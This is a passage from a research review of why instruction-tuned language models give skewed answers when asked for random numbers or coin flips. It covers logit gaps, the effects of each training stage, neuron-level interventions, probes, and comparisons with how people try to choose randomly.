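Truncation had a much larger effect in one case, and the size of the effect depended on the computer. At temperature 0.7, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B gave its top answer a probability of 58 percent on both of Ansari's computers before truncation. After truncation, the probability was 80 percent on one and 68 percent on the other. The two computers round numbers differently, and a tiny difference near the cutoff can decide whether an answer stays on the list. Rounding can also change the top answer at temperature 0 when two answers are nearly tied. The computers usually agreed completely,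 but they gave different top answers in 8 of 125 cases.

### Logit gaps in larger models

GPT-4o is a closed model, so nobody outside OpenAI can run Ansari's full calculation on it. But OpenAI's interface returns the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough when the answers are short. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4o's top two answers this way, in nats. Each nat multiplies the odds between the two answers by $e$, or about 2.72.

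| Odds in the prompt | Gap without the odds | Gap with the odds | Top answer against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 6.50 | 14.75 | 2.5 million to 1 |
| 50/30/20 | not given | 3.75 | 43 to 1 |
| 50/50 between 1 and 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | not given | 9.21 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | 0.00 | over 16 | over 8 million to 1 |

Stating the odds in the prompt widened the gap between the top two answers in both cases where Jang and colleagues measured it with and without the odds, though you would expect a sentence like "choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent" to narrow it. For the five-way request, the top two answers were tied until the prompt gave the odds, and then one of them got nearly all the probability.

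The odds in the prompt do affect the answer. When Jang and colleagues assigned the 70 percent probability to B instead of A, GPT-4o switched from answering A in all 200 calls to answering B in all 200. It also never answered 2, 3 or 4 when the prompt ruled them out. The model uses the stated odds to pick the most likely option, and the rest of the request has almost no effect.

### The temperature that would fix a gap

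The temperature needed to repair a gap follows from the softmax. For two answers A and B with a logit gap of $g$, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{g/T}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{g}{\ln(p_A/p_B)}$$

The temperature of about 17 for GPT-4o's 70/30 request comes from dividing the gap between the two options' log probabilities by $\ln(70/30)$, which is 0.847. A gap of 14 nats requires a temperature of 14 / 0.847 = 16.5, and the measured gap of 14.75 nats requires 17.4. For the five-way request, the top two options should have probabilities of 40 and 30 percent. Since $\ln(40/30)$ is only 0.288, a gap of 16 nats requires a temperature of about 56.

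The formula also gives the largest gap that a user could correct by raising the temperature. At OpenAI's maximum temperature of 2, a 70/30 split needs a gap of 2 × 0.847 = 1.69 nats. A model with that gap would answer A about 84 percent of the time at temperature 1. Users can't get a 70/30 split from a model that favors A more strongly than that.

Even if temperature had no maximum, it would be an awkward way to correct the probabilities. The right setting depends on the gap, which differs from one prompt to the next, so you would have to measure the probabilities first. With three or more options, one setting usually can't fix all the ratios. For the 50/30/20 request, a temperature of 7.3 would put the top two options in the right proportion, but the third would be right only by coincidence.

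### Llama 3.1 under four training recipes

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three of the tuned versions come from Tulu 3, an openly published recipe. The first uses only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example replies. The second uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model to make the better of two replies more likely and the worse one less likely. The third combines both with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own replies and training reinforces the ones that score well. The fourth version is Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

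They collected 1,500 valid answers from each model, each a whole number from 0 to 10, and counted how often each number came up. The base models' answers were less even than a true random generator's, but the tuned models' answers were at least roughly ten times further from even than the base models' on a chi-square measure, which adds up the squared errors in the counts. Llama-Instruct was the least even and answered 7 most of the time. The supervised-only version was the most even of the four tuned models. The base models also chose 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin, which agrees with Ansari's results for 1 to 10.

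A base model might do well here just because its output is more scattered. To test this, West and Potts raised the temperature of each tuned 8B model until its first token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The tuned models still spread their choices less evenly, and much of the extra scatter went to tokens that weren't valid numbers. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the base models' even spread.

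They also asked for lists of ten numbers. The counts became more even, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tulu versions had more even counts than the base model. But the tuned models achieved this partly by avoiding repeats. With 11 numbers to choose from, a random list of ten usually has about three repeats, and only about one list in 650 has none. Every tuned model most often produced lists with no repeats, while both base models most often produced three, as a true random generator would.

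#### Games against an opponent who can read the odds

A model with a lopsided answer distribution can lose to an opponent that exploits it. West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that read the model's next-token probabilities and played whatever would beat the most likely move. A player who chooses evenly would break even on average against any opponent. The 70B base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won. The supervised-only version lost 21 more, and Llama-Instruct lost 50 more.

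The same thing happened in a hiding game with seven spots, where the program searched the spot it expected the model to choose. A player choosing evenly among the spots would escape six times in seven, for a net score (escapes minus captures) of 71 per hundred rounds. The 70B base model scored 51, the supervised-only version 6, and Llama-Instruct −38, with the program finding Llama-Instruct in 69 percent of rounds.

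The base models lost too, so they are good at playing randomly only relative to the tuned models. West and Potts measured how predictable a player was in each round by the probability of its most likely move, which is a third for a player who picks all three moves equally often. For the base models, this probability was usually near a half. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, and the 70B Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds.

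### More training or a different kind of training

The comparisons so far don't show what about tuning makes the answers lopsided. A tuned model has had more training than its base model, and researchers also prompt it differently. Jang and colleagues ran several experiments to separate the effects of these two differences.

They averaged the TV over five requests: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven five-way choices. With 200 draws per request, a perfect random generator would average about 0.04, and a model that always gave the most likely allowed answer would average 0.54. The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.19, 0.20 and 0.20, and their tuned versions scored 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. The tuned Qwen2.5 therefore did no better than repeating one answer for each request. The one exception to the pattern was the 70/30 split, where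 the tuned Llama did better than its base, with a TV of 0.02 against 0.15.

The developers of OLMo-2 released the model at every stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could watch the TV grow:

| OLMo-2 stage | Average TV | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 0.031 |

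The reinforcement learning here rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The last increase is small enough to be somewhat uncertain with 200 calls per request, although a second run with a different seed gave the same order.

Qwen2.5-Coder serves as a control for the amount of training. It starts from the same base model as the ordinary Qwen2.5 and continues on trillions of tokens that aren't instructions. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540. So more training doesn't by itself make the answers lopsided. But the Coder model's extra training was geared toward programming, and a model that continued on a trillion tokens of ordinary conversation might behave differently.

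#### Scaling the weight update

The tuned models in these comparisons got an ordinary chat request, and the base models got three worked examples first. Part of the gap could come from that difference. To remove it, Jang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and changed only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, which leaves a long list of changes $\tau$, and then added a fraction $\alpha$ of the changes back:

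$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. A value of 1.25 goes past the tuned model in the same direction.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to supervised | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

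The average TV rises with the size of the update in both models, apart from a tiny dip at the start for OLMo-2. Between sizes 1 and 1.25, the probability of the top answer at temperature 0 also rose, from 0.48 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 and from 0.85 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. This suggests that the last column doesn't just show a model broken by pushing its weights too far, since a broken model would more likely scatter its answers than concentrate them.

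This experiment also shows that the prompt format can matter. The tuned Qwen2.5 scored 0.459 with the same prompt as its base model and 0.540 with its chat format, so nearly a quarter of its gap from the base model disappears without the chat format. For OLMo-2, the format made almost no difference (0.317 against 0.321).

### Three explanations from training

People asked for a random number tend to name the same few, and models learn from what people write. The base models' lean toward 7 on short ranges fits this. It was there before instruction tuning, so tuning can't be its source. But human text in pretraining doesn't explain the concentration, because some base models' probabilities are close to even.

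Perhaps the example replies in the second stage also carry human habits. If they all carried the same habits, tuned models should end up with the same favorite numbers, which happens for 1 to 10 but not for 1 to 30. Ansari couldn't test this explanation and says that the second-stage training data isn't public for any of the models. But Jang and colleagues describe the full pipeline of one of those models, OLMo-2, as released. If that includes the training examples, someone could search them for requests for a random number and look at the replies, which neither paper does.

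**Rewards for a single best answer.** Reinforcement learning usually scores each reply on its own, so the average reward is $\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of an answer and $r(x)$ is its score. If 7 scores 1 and every other number from 1 to 10 scores 0.99, an even spread averages 0.991, while always answering 7 averages 1. Even a tiny preference for one answer therefore makes always giving that answer the best strategy. Developers usually also penalize a model for moving far from where it started, which limits this effect but doesn't reverse it. Jang and colleagues make the same argument about rewards for single answers but didn't test it experimentally.

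The stage results partly support this explanation. DPO and reinforcement learning made OLMo-2 less even, and the supervised-only Llama was the most even of the tuned versions. But rewards can't be the whole cause, since the supervised stage alone raised OLMo-2's TV from 0.236 to 0.321. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its makers describe as having supervised tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback, had a larger gap from its base model (0.26) than Llama did (0.15).

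Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever reply the example contains. A thousand requests for a random number, paired with evenly distributed replies, would teach a model to spread its choices evenly. But typical examples pair one request with one good reply, and most requests have a best answer, so a model lowers its training error by committing to it. If this tendency carries over to requests with no best answer, the model would strongly favor one number, and which number would depend on small details of the base model and the data. This would fit Ansari's finding that the favorites differ, and it would also explain why supervised fine-tuning makes choices less even without any rewards. None of the four studies tested this explanation by changing the examples and retraining.

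The evidence against simpler explanations is stronger than the evidence for any one of these three over the others. Ansari's calculation shows that truncation isn't the main cause. The Qwen2.5-Coder control shows that extra training alone doesn't explain the effect, and the scaled updates show that the prompt format isn't the whole explanation. The results from Mistral and the supervised stage of OLMo-2 show that the effect can occur without reinforcement learning.

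### How far the results reach

Most of the evidence on base and instruction-tuned pairs comes from small open models. The largest pairs in both Ansari's and Jang's comparisons have 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues say that clean pairs are harder to find at 70 billion, though West and Potts had already compared Llama 3.1 at that size. Their 70B models were less even than their 8B models in every version, including the base, so there is no sign that larger models are more even. But this comparison covers only one family, and the largest commercial models have no public base version.

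Newer closed models differ more than the pairs would suggest. When Jang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a number from 1 to 100, it answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11 percent of calls, and the model gave 59 different numbers. A fair generator would give about 87 in 200 draws, so GPT-5.4 is still uneven, but instruction tuning doesn't have to lead to a single answer. Without GPT-5.4's base model, we can't tell whether tuning narrowed its answers less or a later step widened them again.

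Each OLMo-2 stage starts from the model produced by the stage before, so the table shows where the TV grew in that order. DPO might raise the TV by a different amount in a model that had never had supervised fine-tuning. Separating the effects of the stages would take models trained with every combination of them, which Jang and colleagues leave to future work.

Ansari also had to switch off the reasoning in the Qwen3 models. By default, Qwen3-0.6B starts 99.97 percent of its replies with a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning, so the probability that it starts with a bare number is practically zero. The Qwen3 figures are therefore for a non-default setting. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3's bias was stronger with the reasoning off than with it on, so the computed distributions are probably more lopsided than the models' choices in ordinary use.

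## Tests inside the network

The calculations so far start from the network's last step, which produces the probabilities. Before that step, the text passes through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B). For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to those numbers. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time and contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into logits.

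### Probes, the logit lens and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. To test whether a state carries information about the next coin flip, they record the state at one layer over many flips, label each state with the flip that followed, and fit a weighted sum of its numbers to predict heads or tails. If the predictions are accurate on flips left out of the training, the state carries that information. A poor score doesn't prove the information is missing, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, it may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A good score can also mislead, because a probe can get one by memorizing a label for each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives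 each word a random label and checks how well the probe learns those labels.

The logit lens needs no training. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last one:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The result is the answer the network would give if it stopped at layer $\ell$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that the method assumes the hidden state is already in the format the output layer uses. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes a variant, the tuned lens, that adds a fitted adjustment for each layer.

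Probes and lenses only read the network. In an intervention, researchers change something inside it and rerun the prompt. They can set a neuron's activation to zero, add a fixed amount to it (steering), or replace it with the value it had on a different prompt (patching). If they alter only that component and the answer changes, the component can affect the answer.

### Changing one neuron

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) used interventions to look for neurons that control which number a model picks. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (a related version of the same size), and Qwen3-8B. Asked for a number from 1 to 30, the two smaller models put about 80 percent of the probability on 17, while Qwen3-8B split it between 15 (53 percent) and 17 (47 percent).

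The search for a neuron in Qwen3-4B compared prompts asking for a number from 1 to 30 with prompts for other ranges, such as 1 to 40. It ranked the neurons in the last quarter of the layers by how much the difference in activation should affect the answer, kept the top 20, and zeroed each one separately. Among the neurons that could be zeroed without changing the top answers for 1 to 10, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100, it selected the one whose zeroing most increased the probability of 17 for 1 to 40. An earlier version of the search found one neuron in each of the other two models.

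They then asked for a number from 1 to 40 in up to 20 new wordings, with 32 replies to each:

| Model | Replies of 17, no change | Replies of 17, neuron zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 95% |

Zeroing any one of 100 random neurons with equally large weights raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points. This comparison is limited because a random neuron may have been almost inactive on these prompts, so zeroing it would change little. The decoder sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p of 0.8, which inflates the share of the most likely answer.

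The neuron's effect also depends on the range. Huang and Liu chose the neuron for its effect on 1 to 40, so the new wordings test whether that effect survives rephrasing at the same range. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the effect faded quickly at other ranges. Zeroing the neuron raised the probability of 17 by 28 percentage points for 1 to 35, by 3 for 1 to 38, and not at all for 1 to 45. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing changed the answer for 1 to 20 from 13 to 5, although they had meant to leave that answer unchanged. They found no single neuron that met their criterion in two larger models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

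On 1 to 40, this neuron's normal activity favors numbers that start with 2 or 3, so zeroing it raises numbers that start with 1 relative to those, not 17 in particular. In two prompts that Huang and Liu traced in detail, zeroing the neuron changed the reply from 23 to 17. The neuron's own contribution made up about 7 percent of the shift from 2 to 1 as the first digit, and the response of the MLPs in the last four layers made up about 87 percent. Across twelve prompt templates, zeroing the neuron raised 17 relative to 15 every time for 1 to 40 and lowered it every time for 1 to 30.

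Changing the favorite didn't make the choice more random. Huang and Liu measured the distance from an even spread with KL divergence, which, like TV, is 0 for identical distributions. Zeroing the neuron moved Qwen3-4B's average from 2.31 to 2.30 and left the other two models' averages the same to two decimals. Individual cases moved by 0.1 to 0.2 on average, but some moved toward an even spread and others away from it, so the changes nearly canceled out.

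### Turning 17 into 15

For one prompt, "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", a small increase in the Qwen3-4B neuron's activation changed the reply from 17 to 15. The model writes both numbers digit by digit, so the first token was "1" either way. The second digit changed even though Huang and Liu made the edit only at the last token before the answer and removed it before the network processed the "1".

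The edit could still have an effect because the network stores some of its results for each token, and attention reads them when the network processes later tokens. Huang and Liu swapped the stored results for the edited position between the two runs. Swapping them in all the layers after the edit exchanged the answers completely, and swapping only layers 32 and 33 produced about 68 percent of the shift. So part of the difference between 17 and 15 was already present before the model had written any digit. Huang and Liu don't claim that this stored state represents the complete number.

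The edit switched the model's top answer from 17 to 15 by moving only about 10 percentage points of probability. Before the edit, 17 had 59.6 percent and 15 had 40.4 percent; afterward, 17 had 49.2 percent and 15 had 50.7 percent. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, so this shift changed every reply. Huang and Liu picked this prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which the edit changed the top answer. The edit moved the odds toward 15 in all 18, but in the other 17 the gap between the two numbers was at least 3 nats and the average shift was only 0.28 nats. They also tried twelve new wordings. Only one met their conditions for the follow-up test, which included an answer of 17 before the edit, and its answer was still 17 afterward.

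#### Steering further than the model goes

An edit can push an activation to a value it never takes in ordinary use, which can change a test's result. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a feature, a pattern of activations, that tends to be active when a prompt contains a name unfamiliar to the model. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 33 percent of questions about obscure people and things without steering, and 79 percent with strong steering along that feature. Setting the feature near the top of its ordinary range raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

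Huang and Liu ran a similar check on their neuron. In these models, the answer distributions for an ordinary request and one that asks for equal probabilities differ by a TV of 0.65 to 0.71. If the neuron accounted for that difference, copying its activation from one prompt into the other should shift the answers toward the other prompt's distribution. On a scale where 0 is no movement and 1 is a complete match, the three models scored 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 on average, though 7 to 13 percent of the swaps moved the distribution by more than 0.1 TV, some in the wrong direction. In a related test with requests for a "random" number, copying the whole hidden state at layer 29 scored 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B, while copying the neuron alone scored slightly below zero.

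Huang and Liu therefore treat the neuron as a place where an edit can redirect the choice. They say it is still unknown where the ordinary preference for 17 comes from, which inputs activate the neuron, and what full set of components produces the choice.

### Reading the next coin flip

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, applied a probe and the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models generating sequences of 20 coin flips. These models alternate between heads and tails too often, so their next flip is partly predictable. Using 100 sequences per model, the researchers measured how often each tool correctly predicted the next flip at different depths in the network. Chance accuracy is 50 percent.

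| Model | Lens, start | Lens, halfway | Lens, three quarters | Lens, end | Probe, start | Probe, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 23% | 18% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 54% | 61% | 77% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31% | 31% | 32% | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 52% | 53% | 66% | 63% | 61% |

The decoder's random draws limit how well any probe could predict the flips, so the probes' 63 percent accuracy can be "near-ceiling", as Van Koevering and Kleinberg call it. The lens at the last layer shows which flip the network prefers, and the probes at the start come within about 6 points of the lens's accuracy. Van Koevering and Kleinberg describe the lens as at or below chance until roughly the last quarter of the layers. That is true of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, but the two 8B Llamas are slightly above chance by the middle layers.

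They think the network encodes the next flip from the first layer, in a form unrelated to the output tokens, and uses most of its layers to convert it. The early probe scores have a simpler possible explanation. The software they used lists the hidden states starting from the one before any layer has run. If that is the "start" in their results, the state depends only on the token the model has just written. A probe could then do well by learning that the model usually alternates between heads and tails. In another of their tests, Llama 3.1 alternated on about 65 percent of flips, close to the 63 percent its probe got right at the start.

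This would also explain why the lens starts out below chance. An unrelated encoding should leave its accuracy near 50 percent, but Llama 3.2's lens is wrong 82 percent of the time. If an early state mostly resembles the token just written, the lens will predict a repeat, which is usually wrong for a model that alternates. Van Koevering and Kleinberg don't report a control task that would separate the two explanations, such as a classifier given only the previous flip.

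### A readable signal may not be a used one

Even if a probe does find the next flip, the network might not use that signal to produce it. A clear example comes from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), which trained small transformers on nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the hidden state, but removing the direction the probe had found didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1 point.

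They add that attention may still use the depth signal to work out where to look. The models were tiny, with two layers each, but larger systems show similar gaps between what a probe can read and what affects the output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that affected the count although a probe could barely read it there. It also found last-layer states where a probe could easily read the count, but changing them had no effect. In a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true-or-false probe into smaller features. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's answers only about a third as often as removing features chosen for both alignment and activity.

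The missing experiment for coin flips is to remove the direction that the probe reads and see whether the model still alternates. If it stopped, the network would have been relying on that signal. Continued alternation would be harder to interpret because, as Che and Li note, several components can carry the same information, so removing one can leave the behavior intact. Another test would be to copy the signal from a run where heads came next into a run where tails did, and see whether the model switched to heads.

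### When an answer is settled

People who ask whether a model "chose" 17 usually mean that at some point inside the network, 17 became the only possible answer. This can happen when the answer distribution is very lopsided. Gemma-3-4b puts 99.96 percent on 17, so the answer is all but settled before the decoder draws anything. In Huang and Liu's near tie, with 17 at 60 percent and 15 at 40, the decoder's random number determines which answer appears at temperature 1, mostly when the decoder draws the second digit. A probe inside the network could detect that 17 is favored, but not which number will be drawn, because no internal state determines it.

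If a model writes other text before its answer, its leaning toward that answer can strengthen as it writes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tested this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required the verdict on the last line. At each token they computed the odds between "yes" and "no" from the model's probabilities. They counted the model as committed once the eventual answer had at least 88 percent and stayed ahead from then on. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, including in some runs where the verdict was wrong. Steering changed the odds but didn't reliably flip the answer.

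Those questions had correct answers and the replies were generated at temperature 0, so the results don't directly apply to random choices. The same measurement would work for a random number, with 30 possible answers instead of two. An early leaning also doesn't guarantee the final answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from a trick question that a model answered wrongly, with "walk", in 85 to 100 percent of runs. Even in the rare runs that ended correctly, the model's internal state before it gave any answer indicated "walk".

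A model's bias toward a particular number can also depend on text that has nothing to do with numbers. Huang and Liu gave Qwen3-4B six questions asking for a number from 1 to 30, each followed by the opening "The number is". With ordinary chat formatting, 17 had an average probability of 28 percent. When they inserted an empty block where the model's reasoning would normally go, that average rose to 85 percent.

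## How people choose when asked to be random

The simplest explanation for why the models pick 7 so often is that they copy people, who can't choose evenly on demand either. Psychologists have studied human attempts at randomness for over a century, so there is human data to compare the models with.

### Why people say seven

Psotka and Kubovy (1976), in *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, asked 558 passersby for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Together with three earlier studies, this gave 1,770 answers, of which 28.4 percent were 7, compared with the 10 percent an even spread would give. They then varied the question. Ansari gives their results for numbers in the 20s and the 70s, and the writer Ian Leslie gives the results for two other versions.

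| Question | Answer counted | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 7 | 28.4% |
| 20 to 29 | 27 | 27.7% |
| 70 to 79 | 77 | 15.5% |
| 6 to 15 | 7 | about 17% |
| 0 to 9, with "like 7" added | 7 | about 17% |

These results count against the idea that people simply like the number 7, perhaps because of the seven days of the week. If they did, they should have chosen 77 from the 70s more often than 27 from the 20s, and 7 as often from 6 to 15 as from 0 to 9. The groups for the 20s and 70s were small (166 and 139 people), but a gap as large as the one between 27 and 77 would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

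Psotka and Kubovy suggest that people choose a number that "will appear to comply with the request for a spontaneous response", and so avoid any number that seems to have an obvious reason behind it. Among the digits, that rules out 0 and 1 as endpoints, 5 as the midpoint, the even numbers, and the multiples of 3, leaving only 7. The "like 7" result fits this explanation well, because mentioning 7 makes it an obvious answer.

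The elimination explanation is a conjecture, and it fits some of the results better than others. In the range from 6 to 15, 11 and 13 pass the same tests as 7, which would explain why 7 was less popular there. But 27 was as popular as 7 had been, even though it is a multiple of 3. If people were eliminating numbers in the 20s, they must have judged them by the last digit. *A short note on number preference* argues for combining the cognitive explanation with a cultural one, and notes that the preference for 7 holds at least in Europe and the USA.

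### Favorites beyond ten

Ansari had no human data for the longer ranges, but informal polls provide some. Nextgov's *Human Tendencies and Cybersecurity* (2007) describes an online poll in which 18 percent of 347 people chose 17 when picking a number from 1 to 20. In a reader poll in Discover's *The Power of...7*, 17 and 7 were equally popular.

*What happens if you ask people to pick a number `at random’* (telescoper.blog, 2018) shows the numbers that 6,750 people picked from 1 to 100. The three most common were 69, 77 and 7. In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) asked one group of people for a random number and another for their favorite number. Among the random picks, 5, 67 and 69 tied for most common.

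Tuned models have different favorites. For 1 to 20, the top answer was 14 in 12 of Ansari's 33 tests on tuned models and 17 in only two. For 1 to 100, it was 42 in 13 tests and 73 in six. In Nelson's data, 42 stood out among people's favorite numbers but not among the numbers they gave as random. The polls are weak evidence, since people chose whether to take part and some who answered 69 were probably joking. Still, people and tuned models clearly agree on a favorite only in the shortest range in the human data, and even there people chose from 0 to 9 and models from 1 to 10.

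### Which numbers models avoid

Two groups could have different favorites and still avoid the same kinds of number, so Ansari also tested the elimination rules. He divided the probability a model gives to a kind of number by the probability it would have if every number were equally likely. For example, the range from 1 to 100 has nine multiples of 10, excluding the endpoint 100, so their combined probability would be 9 percent. The base models gave them about 8.3 percent, a ratio of 0.92, while the tuned models gave them almost no probability.

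| Ratio (median across models) | Models | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1, against the average non-endpoint | base | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| | tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Odd numbers, against even ones | base | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| | tuned | 1.64 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Multiples of 10 | base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| | tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
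| | tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The models match the human account most closely in avoiding the endpoints of a range. In all five ranges, base models gave 1 and the top number 0.30 to 0.60 times the probability of an average number in between. Tuned models almost never chose either endpoint.

The preference for odd numbers is harder to measure because a single favorite can make a model appear to have one. Qwen3-4B, for example, gives 17 a probability of 98 percent. Ansari therefore removed each model's top answer, the endpoints and the multiples of 5 before comparing odd with even. After that, 27 of 33 tuned tests favored odd numbers for 1 to 100, but only 21 did for 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, which could easily be chance. Removing the top three answers instead of one cuts the odd-to-even ratio for 1 to 100 from 2.09 to 1.20, so much of the preference comes from a few numbers.

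Models don't avoid the midpoint in the way the human account predicts. Their favorite number from 1 to 5 is 3, the midpoint. Only the tuned models choosing from 1 to 100 ranked a number near the middle slightly below average. It isn't clear whether models avoid multiples of 3, because a preference for primes would look almost the same. Between 1 and 30, the only odd numbers left in the comparison that aren't prime are 9, 21 and 27, which are all multiples of 3.

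**Round numbers.** Language models avoid round numbers only after instruction tuning, and the account of how people choose doesn't include this tendency. The evidence is strongest for the range 1 to 100, because the shorter ranges contain only one or two multiples of 10 that aren't endpoints.

It's unclear whether people avoid round numbers too. Of Psotka and Kubovy's ranges, only 6 to 15 had a multiple of 10 anywhere but at the end, so their experiments could hardly have detected the habit. Their rule against even numbers would also exclude every multiple of 10, but it can't explain what the tuned models do. For 1 to 100, those models give an even number that isn't a multiple of 10 about half the probability of an odd number, and they give multiples of 10 almost none.

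### Coin flips by people, models and a fair coin

Van Koevering and Kleinberg, who trained the coin-flip probes, also compared the flips of six older chat models with those of people and a fair coin. Their human figures come from earlier studies, so the people and the models didn't get the same instructions. These are the shares of heads at temperature 1:

| | Single flip | First flip of 20 |
|---|---|---|
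| Fair coin | 50% | 50% |
| People | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 | 100% | 100% |

The human figure describes how people start a sequence, but Van Koevering and Kleinberg reuse it for single flips. Some of the model figures are also questionable. GPT-3.5 gave no usable sequence in 78 percent of its replies at this temperature. For Gemma 2, they report 100 percent heads at temperature 0, but they note in their appendix that all 100 replies in a separate sample at that temperature were the same refusal.

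The order in which the question mentions heads and tails affects people and some models differently. In the earlier studies, 87 percent of people started with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67 percent did when tails came first. At temperature 1.5, GPT-3.5 also started with heads less often when tails came first, falling from 76 to 50 percent. Qwen and Llama 3 did so more often, rising from 47 to 91 percent and from 50 to 80 percent. Many replies at this temperature were unusable, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

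#### Alternation and runs

People who invent coin flips switch between heads and tails too often, about 60 percent of the time instead of the 50 percent expected from a fair coin. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg split language models' sequences into stretches of eight flips, most models switched about five times out of a possible seven, or 71 percent, even at high temperatures. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often alternated perfectly.

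A sequence that switches too often has too few long runs. A fair coin flipped 20 times has about a 46 percent chance of landing on the same side at least five times in a row. People avoid such runs, and most of the models avoided them even more. Three heads in a row should make up one in eight groups of three, but it almost never appeared in these models' sequences. GPT-3.5 was an exception and sometimes wrote long runs, mostly of tails.

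The models' stretches of eight flips were also too balanced, with close to four heads too often and very many or very few too rarely. People make the same error to a lesser extent.

All this makes the next flip easier to guess. Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a regression that predicts the eighth flip from the previous seven, and measured its average squared error. For a fair coin, the best prediction is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. For people, the best error is slightly above 0.24, about what you would get by knowing only that they switch 60 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). For Llama 3, the error was 0.149, about what you would get if you could guess the next flip with 82 percent confidence. For Llama 3.1, it was 0.248, so its flips were harder to predict than people's.

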